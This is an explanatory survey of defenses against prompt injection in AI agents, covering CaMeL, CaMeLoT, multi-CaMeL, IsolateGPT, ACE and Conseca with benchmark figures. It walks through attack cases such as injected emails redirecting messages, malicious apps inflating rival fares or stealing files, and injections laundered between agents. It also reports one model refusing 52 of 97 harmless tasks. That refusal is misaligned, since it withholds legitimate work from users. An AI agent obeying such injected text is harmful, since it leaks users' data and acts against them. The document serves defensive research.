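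An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one operation at a time and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the quarantined model the text, a question and the type of answer required, such as an email address. As in the dual-LLM pattern, the answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can't read. In the programs that Peters-Gill and colleagues print, the answer also includes a yes-or-no field that records whether the text contained enough information, so the program can take another branch if it didn't.

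The interpreter labels each value as it appears. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of a label. "Sources" records where the value came from, and CaMeL uses this to decide whether to trust it. "Readers" lists who may see it. Text from the user's request is trusted, while tool results may or may not be. For a calendar event, the readers depend on the user and the invitees, and the description is trusted only if the user wrote it.

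A value computed from other values inherits their labels. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for readers in systems of this kind. If *z* is computed from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. This rule is cautious, because the restrictions of both files still apply to a summary that leaves out everything private.

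Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function, a short piece of Python that a person wrote beforehand. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. One policy for AgentDojo's banking tasks denies a password change unless the new password came from the user.

### Following one address

Willison explains the mechanism with a user who wants the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a program with three statements:

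1. `email = get_last_email()` fetches the message. The policy for this tool always allows the call. The message came from outside, so the interpreter labels `email` as untrusted.
2. `address = query_quarantined_llm(...)` has the quarantined model find Bob's address in the message and return it in the form of an email address. Since `address` comes from `email`, it is untrusted too.
3. `send_email(recipient=address, ...)` is meant to send the reminder. The subject and body are fixed text in the program. Before making the call, the interpreter applies the policy for this tool, which requires a trusted recipient.

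The label on the recipient's address shows that it came from an email, which isn't enough to allow the call. The policy can also check the address itself. If the user's policies list it as a known contact, the system sends the reminder without asking the user. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve the address.

If the email contains an injection and the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, the type check lets the address through, as it would in a dual-LLM agent. But the user has never used that address, so the policy blocks the outgoing email unless they approve the address.

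The label would be the same if the email were honest and the address really were Bob's, because CaMeL detects only that the recipient depends on text an attacker could have written, not that there is an attack. Many harmless requests depend on such text too. The reminder can go out only if someone has listed Bob as a contact or the user is there to answer.

The readers part of the label can avoid some of these questions. Kolluri and colleagues describe a rule that lets a tool send data only if every recipient is already allowed to read it. In the earlier request to send Bob a document, the rule would allow the email if Bob has access to the file, even though his address came from the meeting notes. It would block an attacker's address. But the rule only keeps documents from people who aren't allowed to read them, so someone who edited the notes could still make the agent send Bob a different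 file that he is allowed to read.

### What the program guarantees and what needs a policy

Some of CaMeL's protection comes from the program and holds even if nobody writes a policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this protection control-flow integrity, a term from software security. They define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions.

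The definition allows untrusted data to affect which branch of the program runs, as long as the branch was already in the program. It also doesn't limit the arguments to tool calls. An agent that sent Bob's reminder to an attacker would still have control-flow integrity, because sending one email was in the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. They call an agent CaMeL-secure under a given set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and those policies govern every tool call. If the set of policies is empty, the two properties are the same.

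*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), a later version of *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimates how many attacks a fixed program can stop without a policy. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task wouldn't contain, such as a payment when the user only asked for a summary of transactions. A fixed program generally stops these attacks by itself. In the other 47, the program could serve the attacker as well as the user, so stopping the attack can require a policy.

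The one exception among the 97 was a user task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool and let the file's contents choose among them. In two runs without policies, an attacker who controlled the file succeeded. The program arguably still had control-flow integrity, since every call was in it from the start, but that guarantee restricts an attacker only as much as the program does.

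### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL's designers acknowledged that people have to write and maintain its policies. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for the tools with side effects in AgentDojo's small simulated world. Foerster and colleagues point out that this work takes expertise and that no method derives the policies automatically. Most users can't tell which permission creates which risk, and they differ in what they are willing to share. Foerster and colleagues conclude that people would need help from a specially trained model, though its policies might be wrong.

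Willison admired CaMeL but said that anything requiring end users to think about security policies made him nervous. He had worked on application security for two decades and still found such policies hard to reason about.

Strict policies also stop legitimate work. In tests by Garby and colleagues, turning them on roughly halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. According to Kolluri and colleagues, one avoidable cause is that the privileged model isn't given the policies, so it may write a program that violates one when another program would have done the job. They built Prudentia, an agent whose planner is given both the policies and the labels. It is based on Microsoft's FIDES, which also tracks labels. On AgentDojo, Prudentia cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals.

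They also argue that researchers measure such systems unfairly. Evaluations usually count a blocked call as a failure, although in practice the agent could ask the user for approval. They also compare these systems with an undefended agent that can do anything without asking, which few companies would allow. Kolluri and colleagues instead count the approvals an agent needs to finish its tasks. By this measure labels help, because the agent has to ask only about calls it can't show to be safe.

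If a user wants Prudentia to carry out ten items from an emailed to-do list, it can also ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort but makes the single answer more important, because vouching for an email with an unnoticed injection lets the injection reach the planner.

Approvals protect users only if users think about them. CaMeL's designers warned of user fatigue, the tendency to approve everything after too many prompts. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agents in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval while they work. A request to reorganize code can lead to dozens of approval prompts. None of the 21 agents lets users see or set labels for how far to trust each piece of data, so there is little evidence of how ordinary people would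 handle CaMeL's labels.

Asking less often may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which agents tried actions beyond the user's task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of participants wrote standing rules for their agent. Of the 245 excessive actions in that group, 148 went ahead, 133 of them after the participant approved a prompt. The rule-writers let the agent read private messages 74% of the time, compared with 35% in a group that saw a prompt for every action. The comparison is imperfect, because the rule-writers saw a prompt only if their own rule was to ask. The study didn't involve CaMeL, whose policies return a reason with each denial. Users might pay more attention to a prompt explaining that an address came from a stranger's email than to a bare request for permission.

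### Where the labels can be wrong

A policy can't work properly if the labels it reads are wrong. The CaMeL paper does not prove that the interpreter always tracks labels correctly, and it names this as important future work. Garby and colleagues have since found several gaps.

CaMeL's labels can miss information that leaks when the program skips a step. CaMeL changes a variable's label when it runs a line that changes the variable. If a private bank balance determines whether that line runs and the program skips it, the unchanged variable reveals something about the balance, but its label still allows anyone to read it. Computer scientists have known about this problem for decades. A more ordinary fault is that inserting an untrusted value into fixed text can make the result count as trusted.

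When a program fails, CaMeL can have the privileged model write a new one. The loop that manages these attempts is another gap, because it runs outside the interpreter and doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on private data, so each failure may reveal a little of that data, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit the leak, but without a formal guarantee.

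An attacker can't simply write a program that exploits these gaps, because the privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text. The danger is that the model accidentally writes a program with a vulnerable structure. Garby and colleagues' own system avoids this by tracking labels through every operation, including retries, and they have a computer-checked proof that it does so correctly.

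### CaMeLoT: checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, which may be late. Nikolaou and colleagues imagine an agent that helps a company's security team respond to alerts. One rule requires human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, which happens at the end of a long investigation. If the program doesn't ask for approval, CaMeL detects this only after making all the earlier calls. Other rules, such as a requirement that the agent resolve or escalate every ticket it opens, don't concern any single call.

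CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, adds a check between writing the program and running it:

1. Software turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of all the points the program can reach and the steps between them. It treats every branch as possible and assumes that a loop may repeat or end at any time.
2. The software marks which tools the program has called by each point, and which arguments may come from untrusted sources.
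3. A model checker, which is ordinary software and not a language model, searches the map for any path that breaks a rule.
4. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of that path and revises the program. The cycle repeats until the program passes or reaches a limit on the number of repairs.

The rules use temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. One of them is

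`AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)`

where `AG` means "at every point on every path." A program that reads a message channel, extracts Bob's address and writes to him breaks this rule at its last step. CaMeLoT rejects it before the agent has opened the channel. The rule about tickets uses `AF`, meaning "eventually, on every path."

An early check has less information. Who can read a file may be unknown until the agent opens it, so CaMeLoT leaves rules about readers to CaMeL's checks during the run. If CaMeLoT can't tell whether a value will be trustworthy, it assumes the value won't be and may reject a safe program. With these limits, it could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo.

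Nikolaou and colleagues then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. In 22 cases, the program didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 programs and blocking 17. All 17 blocked programs were for legitimate tasks, since there were no attacks. CaMeLoT blocked them before they started, but the users still didn't get what they asked for.

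In the security-team example, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This shows that the new rules work, but it isn't a fair comparison, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A model picks requirements from a fixed set of forms, such as "this tool must run before that one," and software translates them into logic. For 85 of the 97 tasks, the model identified exactly the tools with side effects that the task required. These rules help catch programs that are safe but don't complete the task. They also bring CaMeL closer to the second family of defenses, because a model now writes some of the rules.

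### Multi-CaMeL: when one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, passes parts of a task to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The orchestrator gets the applicants' details from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarize them, and tells a notification agent to send the summary. An attacker has planted an injection in the database. The privileged models of the orchestrator and the database agent never read it, so both agents follow their original programs. But the orchestrator's message to the notification agent contains the summary, and the notification agent treats the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model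 reads the injection and adds a call that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

They also prove a general version for systems in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools. They assume that for any agent, some request will make it call one tool and then use the result in a call to another. Consider an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data. If it has a child, some request will make it put that data into the child's instructions. If it has a parent, it can return the data to the parent, which can include it in the next instruction it sends back. In both cases, untrusted data can influence an agent's program, so any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity. The proof shows that some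 request is always dangerous, not that every request is.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and variables, which that model can use in its program but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their labels as they move between agents. In the applicant example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the enclosed text to Julie and pass the summary as a variable.

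Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and setup without policies, so the results measure only control-flow integrity. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The table gives the results by model, with utility measured without attacks.

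| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Utility, no defense | Utility, CaMeL in each agent | Utility, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
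| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The utility figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out the tasks it refused. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. With those tasks included, its utility was 69.1% with no defense and 52.6% with multi-CaMeL.

The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, but the attacks weren't written to exploit the gap between agents. Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering, so an attacker who used it deliberately would probably succeed more often. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defense, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks are now too weak against some models to show much about how well a defense works.

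The loss of utility depends heavily on the model. Multi-CaMeL lowered Claude Fable 5's utility by about 7 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by more than 50. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the losses were about 21 points for Claude Fable 5, 8 for GPT-5.5, and 33 for GPT-4.1. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a child agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead, and the parent's program continued as normal.

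Multi-CaMeL covers only systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent has a single parent. Agents that talk as equals or share memory would need further rules. Multi-CaMeL also relies on CaMeL's interpreter to recognize when an instruction depends on a tool's output, so it inherits the gaps that Garby and colleagues found in how the interpreter tracks skipped steps.

### CaMeL for agents that operate a screen

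An agent that works through a computer's screen clicks and types instead of calling a tool such as "send email," and the right place to click depends on what the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL therefore relies on the branching programs described earlier.

In each part of such a program, the quarantined model, which can interpret images, describes the screen. A second call compares the description with what the planner expected, such as an open login page. The program clicks or types only if the two match, and otherwise takes another branch. The planner's instructions also include ready-made routines for common situations, such as cookie notices, so the planner doesn't have to work these out each time.

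With a small open model reading the screen, the pattern raised the number of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60. But it also made the programs much longer, averaging 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

Foerster and colleagues say the design improved the performance of small open models by up to 19%, but that figure compares three attempts by the protected agent with one by the unprotected agent. With one attempt each, the protected agent completed 15.0% of the 339 tasks that software could score, and the unprotected agent completed 17.7%. Multiple attempts help only if something can identify the successful one, and they don't suit tasks such as making a payment, where a failed attempt may already have moved the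 money.

In a comparison of nine planning models on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed the most with 12, followed by Grok-4 with 10. Weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens. Some wrote almost the same program on every attempt, so retrying seldom helped.

The agent lacks CaMeL's protection for data. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, which could mean "log in" on one screen and "delete" on another. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out. Besides the fake cookie notice described earlier, they tested an advertisement with slightly altered pixels on a medical website. The agent was supposed to open a database of natural products, but the altered image made the quarantined model choose a link to a particular drug and give a plausible reason for it. Neither of their two extra checks caught the mistake.

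To cause more serious harm, such as a transfer of money, an attacker would generally have to mislead the quarantined model several times in a row, in a program that already included the transfer. To get CaMeL's full protection, developers would need a reliable way to translate a click into the action it performs, so that a policy could check that action.

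## IsolateGPT: a separate model for each app

CaMeL's privileged model trusts the tool descriptions it reads. That is reasonable when one developer wrote all the tools, but assistants such as ChatGPT also run apps from other companies. Each of these apps consists of a plain-language description of what it does, which the model reads, and usually a connection to the company's servers. The descriptions and results of all the apps usually go into the same model input, so text from one app can change how the model uses another or lead it to reveal data the user shared for a different purpose.

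*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) treats every app as a possible attacker and gives each one its own model. The researchers had presented the design earlier as *SECGPT*, in a 2024 poster of that name. The idea comes from web browsers and phones. Chrome, for example, runs websites in separate processes to keep a malicious site away from another site's data.

In Wu and colleagues' threat model, an attacker may publish a malicious app or send malicious content to a benign one in order to control another app or the assistant, or to steal data. They also want to prevent accidents caused by vague language. They trust the company that runs the assistant, and they assume that its models can be misled but aren't malicious.

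### The hub and the spokes

IsolateGPT's hub interacts with the user. It contains a model that plans which apps a request needs, a memory of the user's exchanges with all the apps, and an operator, which is ordinary software that passes messages between the parts. Each app runs in a spoke, which has its own model, memory and operator. The hub and the spokes run as separate processes, and each app can contact only its own internet domain.

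Unlike either model in the dual-LLM pattern, a spoke's model both reads its app's results and calls that app. An injection can still take over a spoke's model, but the design limits what that model can reach.

Some requests need several apps, so the spokes use a protocol to request help from one another through the hub. Each spoke receives a list of general functions, such as web browsing or scheduling meetings, but isn't told which apps the user has installed. When a spoke requests one of these functions, the hub replies with the required message format and a temporary identifier for the other spoke. The operators drop messages in the wrong format. This works well for dates and numbers, but a free-text message can contain a prompt injection and still have the correct format. Wu and colleagues knew of no reliable way to detect these injections automatically, so they have the user review free-text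 messages.

The user can allow an exchange once, for the current session or permanently, but can't give permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Before any app runs, the hub's planner lists the apps it expects to need. If a spoke requests something else, the permission prompt includes a warning. In an example from *IsolateGPT* (2025), the slides for a conference talk, a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The plan contains only a mailbox search, so a request to fetch a file from the user's cloud drive triggers a warning.

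### Attaching a file to an email

Wu and colleagues illustrate the design with a request to email John Doe the file `annual_report.pdf` from a cloud drive. IsolateGPT handles it as follows:

1. The hub's planner chooses the email app as the main app and the cloud-drive app as its helper.
2. With the user's permission, the hub's operator starts the email spoke and gives it the request and any saved data it needs.
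3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file it can't fetch. Its operator asks the hub for that function, and the user approves.
4. The hub sends the email spoke the format for a file request and the format of the expected response.
5. The email spoke requests `annual_report.pdf`. The user approves, and the hub passes the request to the cloud-drive spoke.
6. The cloud-drive spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns it. The user approves again, and the hub passes the file to the email spoke.
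7. The email spoke prepares the message, and the user gives final consent before it goes out.
8. The hub tells the user the result.

This adds up to five approvals for one email, unless the user has already given a broader permission for some of the steps.

### Four case studies

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation. Both used GPT-4. The first two case studies involved an attacker, and the other two involved only badly worded apps.

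- **App compromise.** A user asked for the cheaper of two rides. In VanillaGPT, a malicious ride app called Quick Ride made the assistant add $10 to the fare of its competitor, Metro Hail. In IsolateGPT, Quick Ride's instructions affected only its own spoke, and both fares came out unchanged.
- **Data theft.** A malicious email made VanillaGPT send the attacker a sensitive file from the user's cloud drive and then delete the evidence. In IsolateGPT, the email app needed the user's permission to reach the cloud drive, and the attack failed.
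- **Accidental exposure.** A user gave a health app details of a recent heart operation and later asked a travel app to book a flight. The travel app's description asked for "personal user information," and VanillaGPT passed on the medical details. IsolateGPT tried to share the same data but had to ask first. After refusing, the user had to enter the travel details by hand.
- **Altered behavior.** One installed app told the model to treat every request as a prompt for fiction, and another told it to diagnose symptoms factually. When a user reported fatigue and pain, VanillaGPT mixed a story with a diagnosis. IsolateGPT ran only the diagnosis app.

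The second and third results depend on the user's answer. The instructions for reproducing them tell the tester to refuse the permission requests.

### Benchmark attacks, functionality and speed

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues used InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections planted in app results. They added 544 attacks on data in the assistant's memory, for a total of 1,598 attacks. An attack on IsolateGPT could succeed only if the user approved a request, so they counted how often a permission prompt appeared.

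| Attacker's goal | Attacks | Success against VanillaGPT | Permission prompt in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an app do harm | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the assistant's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The attack success rate for IsolateGPT is therefore between zero, if the user refuses every request, and 7.6%, if the user approves them all. Every request carried a warning. The test didn't measure how often harmless requests also trigger warnings, which affects whether users take them seriously. The low figures for the assistant's memory are partly due to the benchmark, because the data may be stored under different names from those used in the attacks.

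Isolation had almost no effect on how well the system worked. Both systems gave the correct final answer to every query that needed one app or several separate apps, and to 95% of those that needed apps to exchange data. The tasks were fairly artificial, such as typing a word with 26 apps that each type one letter.

IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for 78 of the 103 queries (75.73%). But 42 of the 103 didn't use an app, and the delay was much longer for queries that used several.

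| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT, average seconds | IsolateGPT, average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Several separate apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 |
| Apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 |

Most of the added time went to planning and to retrieving saved data. The test granted all permissions automatically, so the figures exclude the time a person would spend reading permission prompts. On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. Wu and colleagues didn't optimize their prototype for speed and started every spoke from scratch for each query, which a real system wouldn't need to do.

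### Harm within one app, and careless approvals

Wu and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that stay within a single app. An email app can both read and send mail, so a malicious message could make the app's model forward the user's other messages without contacting another spoke. The only remaining protection is the confirmation prompt shown to the user before each email goes out.

A false value can also pass between apps in the correct format. If an attacker has changed Bob's address in the shared meeting notes, the cloud-drive spoke may pass the wrong address to the email spoke. The hub would not flag this expected exchange, so the user would have to notice the error. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, similarly notes that IsolateGPT and several other defenses restrict what an agent may do but can't establish that an authorized decision is correct.

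IsolateGPT therefore depends heavily on the person answering its permission prompts, who may approve too much, as most testers in the Anthropic study did. Wu and colleagues call their permission system preliminary and leave a fuller one to later work.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by IsolateGPT's designers and another researcher, takes up that problem. The researchers asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in various situations. Participants often allowed too much or too little for the task. Their choices were fairly consistent, though, and a model that combined a person's past answers with those of similar people predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 66.9% when it had no past answers from the person. Such a model could spare users many prompts, but even at the higher accuracy it would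 get about one decision in seven wrong.

### How apps could still influence the hub

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, a paper first released in April 2025, tested the public IsolateGPT code and found that malicious apps could still interfere with other apps. They returned to the comparison of Metro Hail and Quick Ride fares and demonstrated three problems:

- Quick Ride's output could make the assistant stop with a vague error message before it had checked Metro Hail's fare.
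- Quick Ride's output could make the assistant report an inflated fare for Metro Hail, which isolation had prevented in the original case study.
- Quick Ride's description could make the hub's planner leave Metro Hail out of the comparison without telling the user.

The first two problems arise because the hub in the public code contains a second model. This model chooses which app to run next, reads the app's output and then chooses again, so an injection in that output can reach a model that controls the rest of the task. The IsolateGPT paper describes the hub's operator as ordinary software, so the code exposes the hub more than the published design does. But some model still has to read both apps' answers to combine them. In the published design, that model runs in an otherwise empty spoke, and it could be vulnerable too if the answers may contain free text.

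The third problem is part of the published design, because the planner chooses apps by reading their descriptions. Wu and colleagues assumed that someone had vetted the descriptions, as an app store might. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls everything about a malicious app, including its description. Li and colleagues demonstrated the problems on single examples and didn't measure how often such attacks work.

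### ACE: a plan written without seeing the apps

Their own system, ACE ("Abstract-Concrete-Execute"), also isolates apps, but it makes the whole plan before reading anything an app's developer wrote. *AgentSys* (2026) accordingly classes it with plan-then-execute designs. ACE works in five steps:

1. A model reads the user's request and invents "abstract apps" that would be useful for it, each with a name, a description, and specified types of input and output. For a request to summarize a file, it might invent a document loader and a text summarizer.
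2. The model writes a program in a restricted form of Python that uses these abstract apps.
3. Software finds installed apps with similar descriptions. Another model judges whether each one can do the job of a given abstract app, and writes code to convert between their formats.
4. Software checks the whole program for forbidden flows of information.
5. The program runs, and each app runs in its own container with only the access it needs.

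The planning model may also receive a general description of what the assistant can do, as long as the description comes from a trusted source and contains no text from the apps.

In step 3, the model considers each pair of abstract and installed apps separately. Quick Ride's description can therefore affect whether ACE uses Quick Ride, but not whether it uses Metro Hail. App outputs can't change the plan either, because the program treats them only as data of a given type. In the fare comparison, Quick Ride returned text where the program expected a number. ACE reported an error for Quick Ride and the correct fare for Metro Hail.

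The check in step 4 uses labels for sensitive data, such as "financial," "medical" and "personal." Each app has a clearance, which is the set of labels it may see. An app may receive the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ only if

labels(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ labels(*x*ₙ) ⊆ clearance(app)

If a program loads the user's bank details, labeled "financial," and passes them to an email app cleared only for "personal" data, ACE rejects the program before it runs. ACE gives an app's output every label in the app's clearance, because the app might have used any data it was allowed to see. This cautious rule can block harmless plans.

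The check also covers leaks through branches, which CaMeL can miss. If a secret determines which branch runs, ACE adds the secret's labels to anything that either branch changes. But Li and colleagues can't guarantee that the check catches every leak, because Python's behavior is too complex to analyze fully. The check also relies on people to label their requests and assign clearances correctly.

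### How ACE performed

ACE blocked all three of the new attacks. It also never ran an attacker's app in InjecAgent's 1,054 original cases, whichever model it used. Its usefulness depended more on the model. It ran the app that the user's task required in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen-2.5-72B. InjecAgent's apps are simple simulations, so these figures don't show whether the user would have received a correct answer.

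On Agent Security Bench, ACE ran an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as security failures, because ACE chose the apps for descriptions that suited the task, not because of an injection. In one case, a user asked about investing in a new sector, and the attacker's app offered market analysis. That scoring is fair for a test of prompt injection, but in practice ACE could choose a malicious app with an accurate description in the same way, and the app would then receive whatever data the task gave it.

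The tests of functionality used some of the same tasks as IsolateGPT's, but with newer models.

| Correct final results | IsolateGPT, GPT-4 | ACE, GPT-4o | ACE, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing with one app | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Typing with 26 apps | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Questions about a database | 95% | 81.0% | 85.7% |

ACE was less reliable on the harder tasks despite the newer models. On the one-app task, it took 11.7 seconds with GPT-4.1, compared with 39.2 for IsolateGPT. The newer model probably explains much of the difference, since even the unprotected VanillaGPT had taken 32.0 seconds on that task. ACE's cost rises with the number of installed apps, because a model has to compare them with the abstract ones. A query cost about $0.01 with one app and $0.27 with 26.

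Many of ACE's failures come from this matching. Asked to "find my future flight," an early version invented an app that searched for flights to book. The installed app looked up existing reservations, so the matching model rejected it and the task failed. An ordinary planner would have seen the reservation app and interpreted the request correctly. *SPA*, a later system with an optional mode based on ACE's abstract apps, also reports that this mode failed mainly because the invented apps didn't match the installed ones.

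The labels in ACE's examples show who may see a value, not whether it is true. If Quick Ride had returned a false fare as a number, the program would have accepted it. *SPA* also tracks whether values come from trusted sources, and rejects plans that use untrusted values in sensitive actions. With its information-flow checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but utility without an attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many ordinary tasks depend on outside information.

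## Conseca: an isolated model writes the permissions

Conseca, a design from the second family of defenses, keeps untrusted content away from the policy model, which writes the rules, but not from the model that chooses the agent's actions. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), an operating-systems workshop paper, presented the idea and a small prototype.

Tsai and Bagdasarian observe that few actions are harmful in themselves. Emailing a medical result to the user's doctor is ordinary, but emailing it to the user's manager may be a serious leak. A person who writes the rules beforehand, as CaMeL requires, can't foresee every such case, so the rules are too strict for some requests and too loose for others. Ideally, a security expert would write a new policy for each request. They use a language model as a substitute.

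### What each model sees

Tsai and Bagdasarian call the model that chooses the actions the planner. A request goes through Conseca as follows:

1. The user sends a request. Before the agent acts, the developer's software gives the policy model the request, the tool documentation and the trusted context, which is information the developer considers safe from attackers.
2. The policy model writes the policy. For each tool, it states whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why.
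3. The planner, which can read everything, proposes an action.
4. The enforcer compares the action with the policy.
5. If the policy allows the action, the software runs it and returns the result to the planner. The result may contain an injection, but the policy model never sees it.
6. If the policy forbids the action, the planner receives the written reason. It can then propose something else or ask the user to confirm.

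The last four steps repeat until the task is finished. An injection can take over the planner at step 5, but it can't change the policy or how the enforcer applies it, because the enforcer only checks whether the arguments fit the rules. The same limits apply when the planner makes a mistake without an injection.

The policy model's instructions include several good policies to imitate. As an illustration, Tsai and Bagdasarian give a rule that restricts `rm`, the Linux command that deletes files, to the folder for temporary files, with the reason "only remove temporary files when organizing."

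The reasons are meant partly for the planner, which can use them to find an action that the policy permits. In the prototype, the agent gives up after about 10 failed commands in a row. People can read the reasons too. A developer can ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts, or keep a log for someone to audit later. But each reason is only the model's explanation of a rule, and the enforcer doesn't use the explanation. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or perhaps automated checks, to make sure each reason matches its rule.

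### A policy for urgent work emails

In the main published example, the user is Alice, and her request is "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent." The policy model also receives a list of usernames and email addresses. In short form, its policy is:

| Tool | Allowed? | Limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | The sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent" | The task is to send urgent replies to people at work |
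| `delete_email` | No | None needed | The task doesn't involve deleting emails |

An injection in one of Alice's emails could no longer make the agent empty her mailbox or write to an outside address. But the policy doesn't limit the body of the message, so a hijacked agent could send private information to any colleague under an "urgent" subject line. The subject-line rule could also block a legitimate reply to an urgent email whose subject was "Server down."

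The full reason and the rule don't quite agree either. The reason requires the recipient to be on the list of users from work, but the rule accepts any address at work.com. An auditor would have to notice this kind of mismatch. The prototype's rules are regular expressions, which are patterns that software matches against text, and it is easy to make them too permissive. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language for later versions, with conditions such as "starts with" or "greater than."

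In their conference talk, Tsai and Bagdasarian showed a policy for a similar request, to forward emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The policy allowed the agent to email anyone at work.com. A tighter rule would have had to name the engineer, but the user's request didn't include a name.

### Choosing the trusted context

The policy model can write tighter rules when it is given more context. If it can see the user's email addresses, it may be able to limit an email's recipients to `myteam@work.com` instead of allowing every address at work.com. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. If an attacker could get such an address included in the context, the policy model would read it and might write a policy that helps the attacker.

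Tsai and Bagdasarian leave this choice to the developer, who might trust addresses from a domain the company monitors. They also suggest asking users to set rough boundaries, or cleaning up tool output so that more of it is safe to show to the policy model.

Conseca's prototype trusts the user's email categories and addresses, the names of all files and folders, the username, the time and the date. Trusting file names is questionable because whoever emails an attachment usually chooses its name, and if the user saves the attachment, that name becomes part of the trusted context for later requests.

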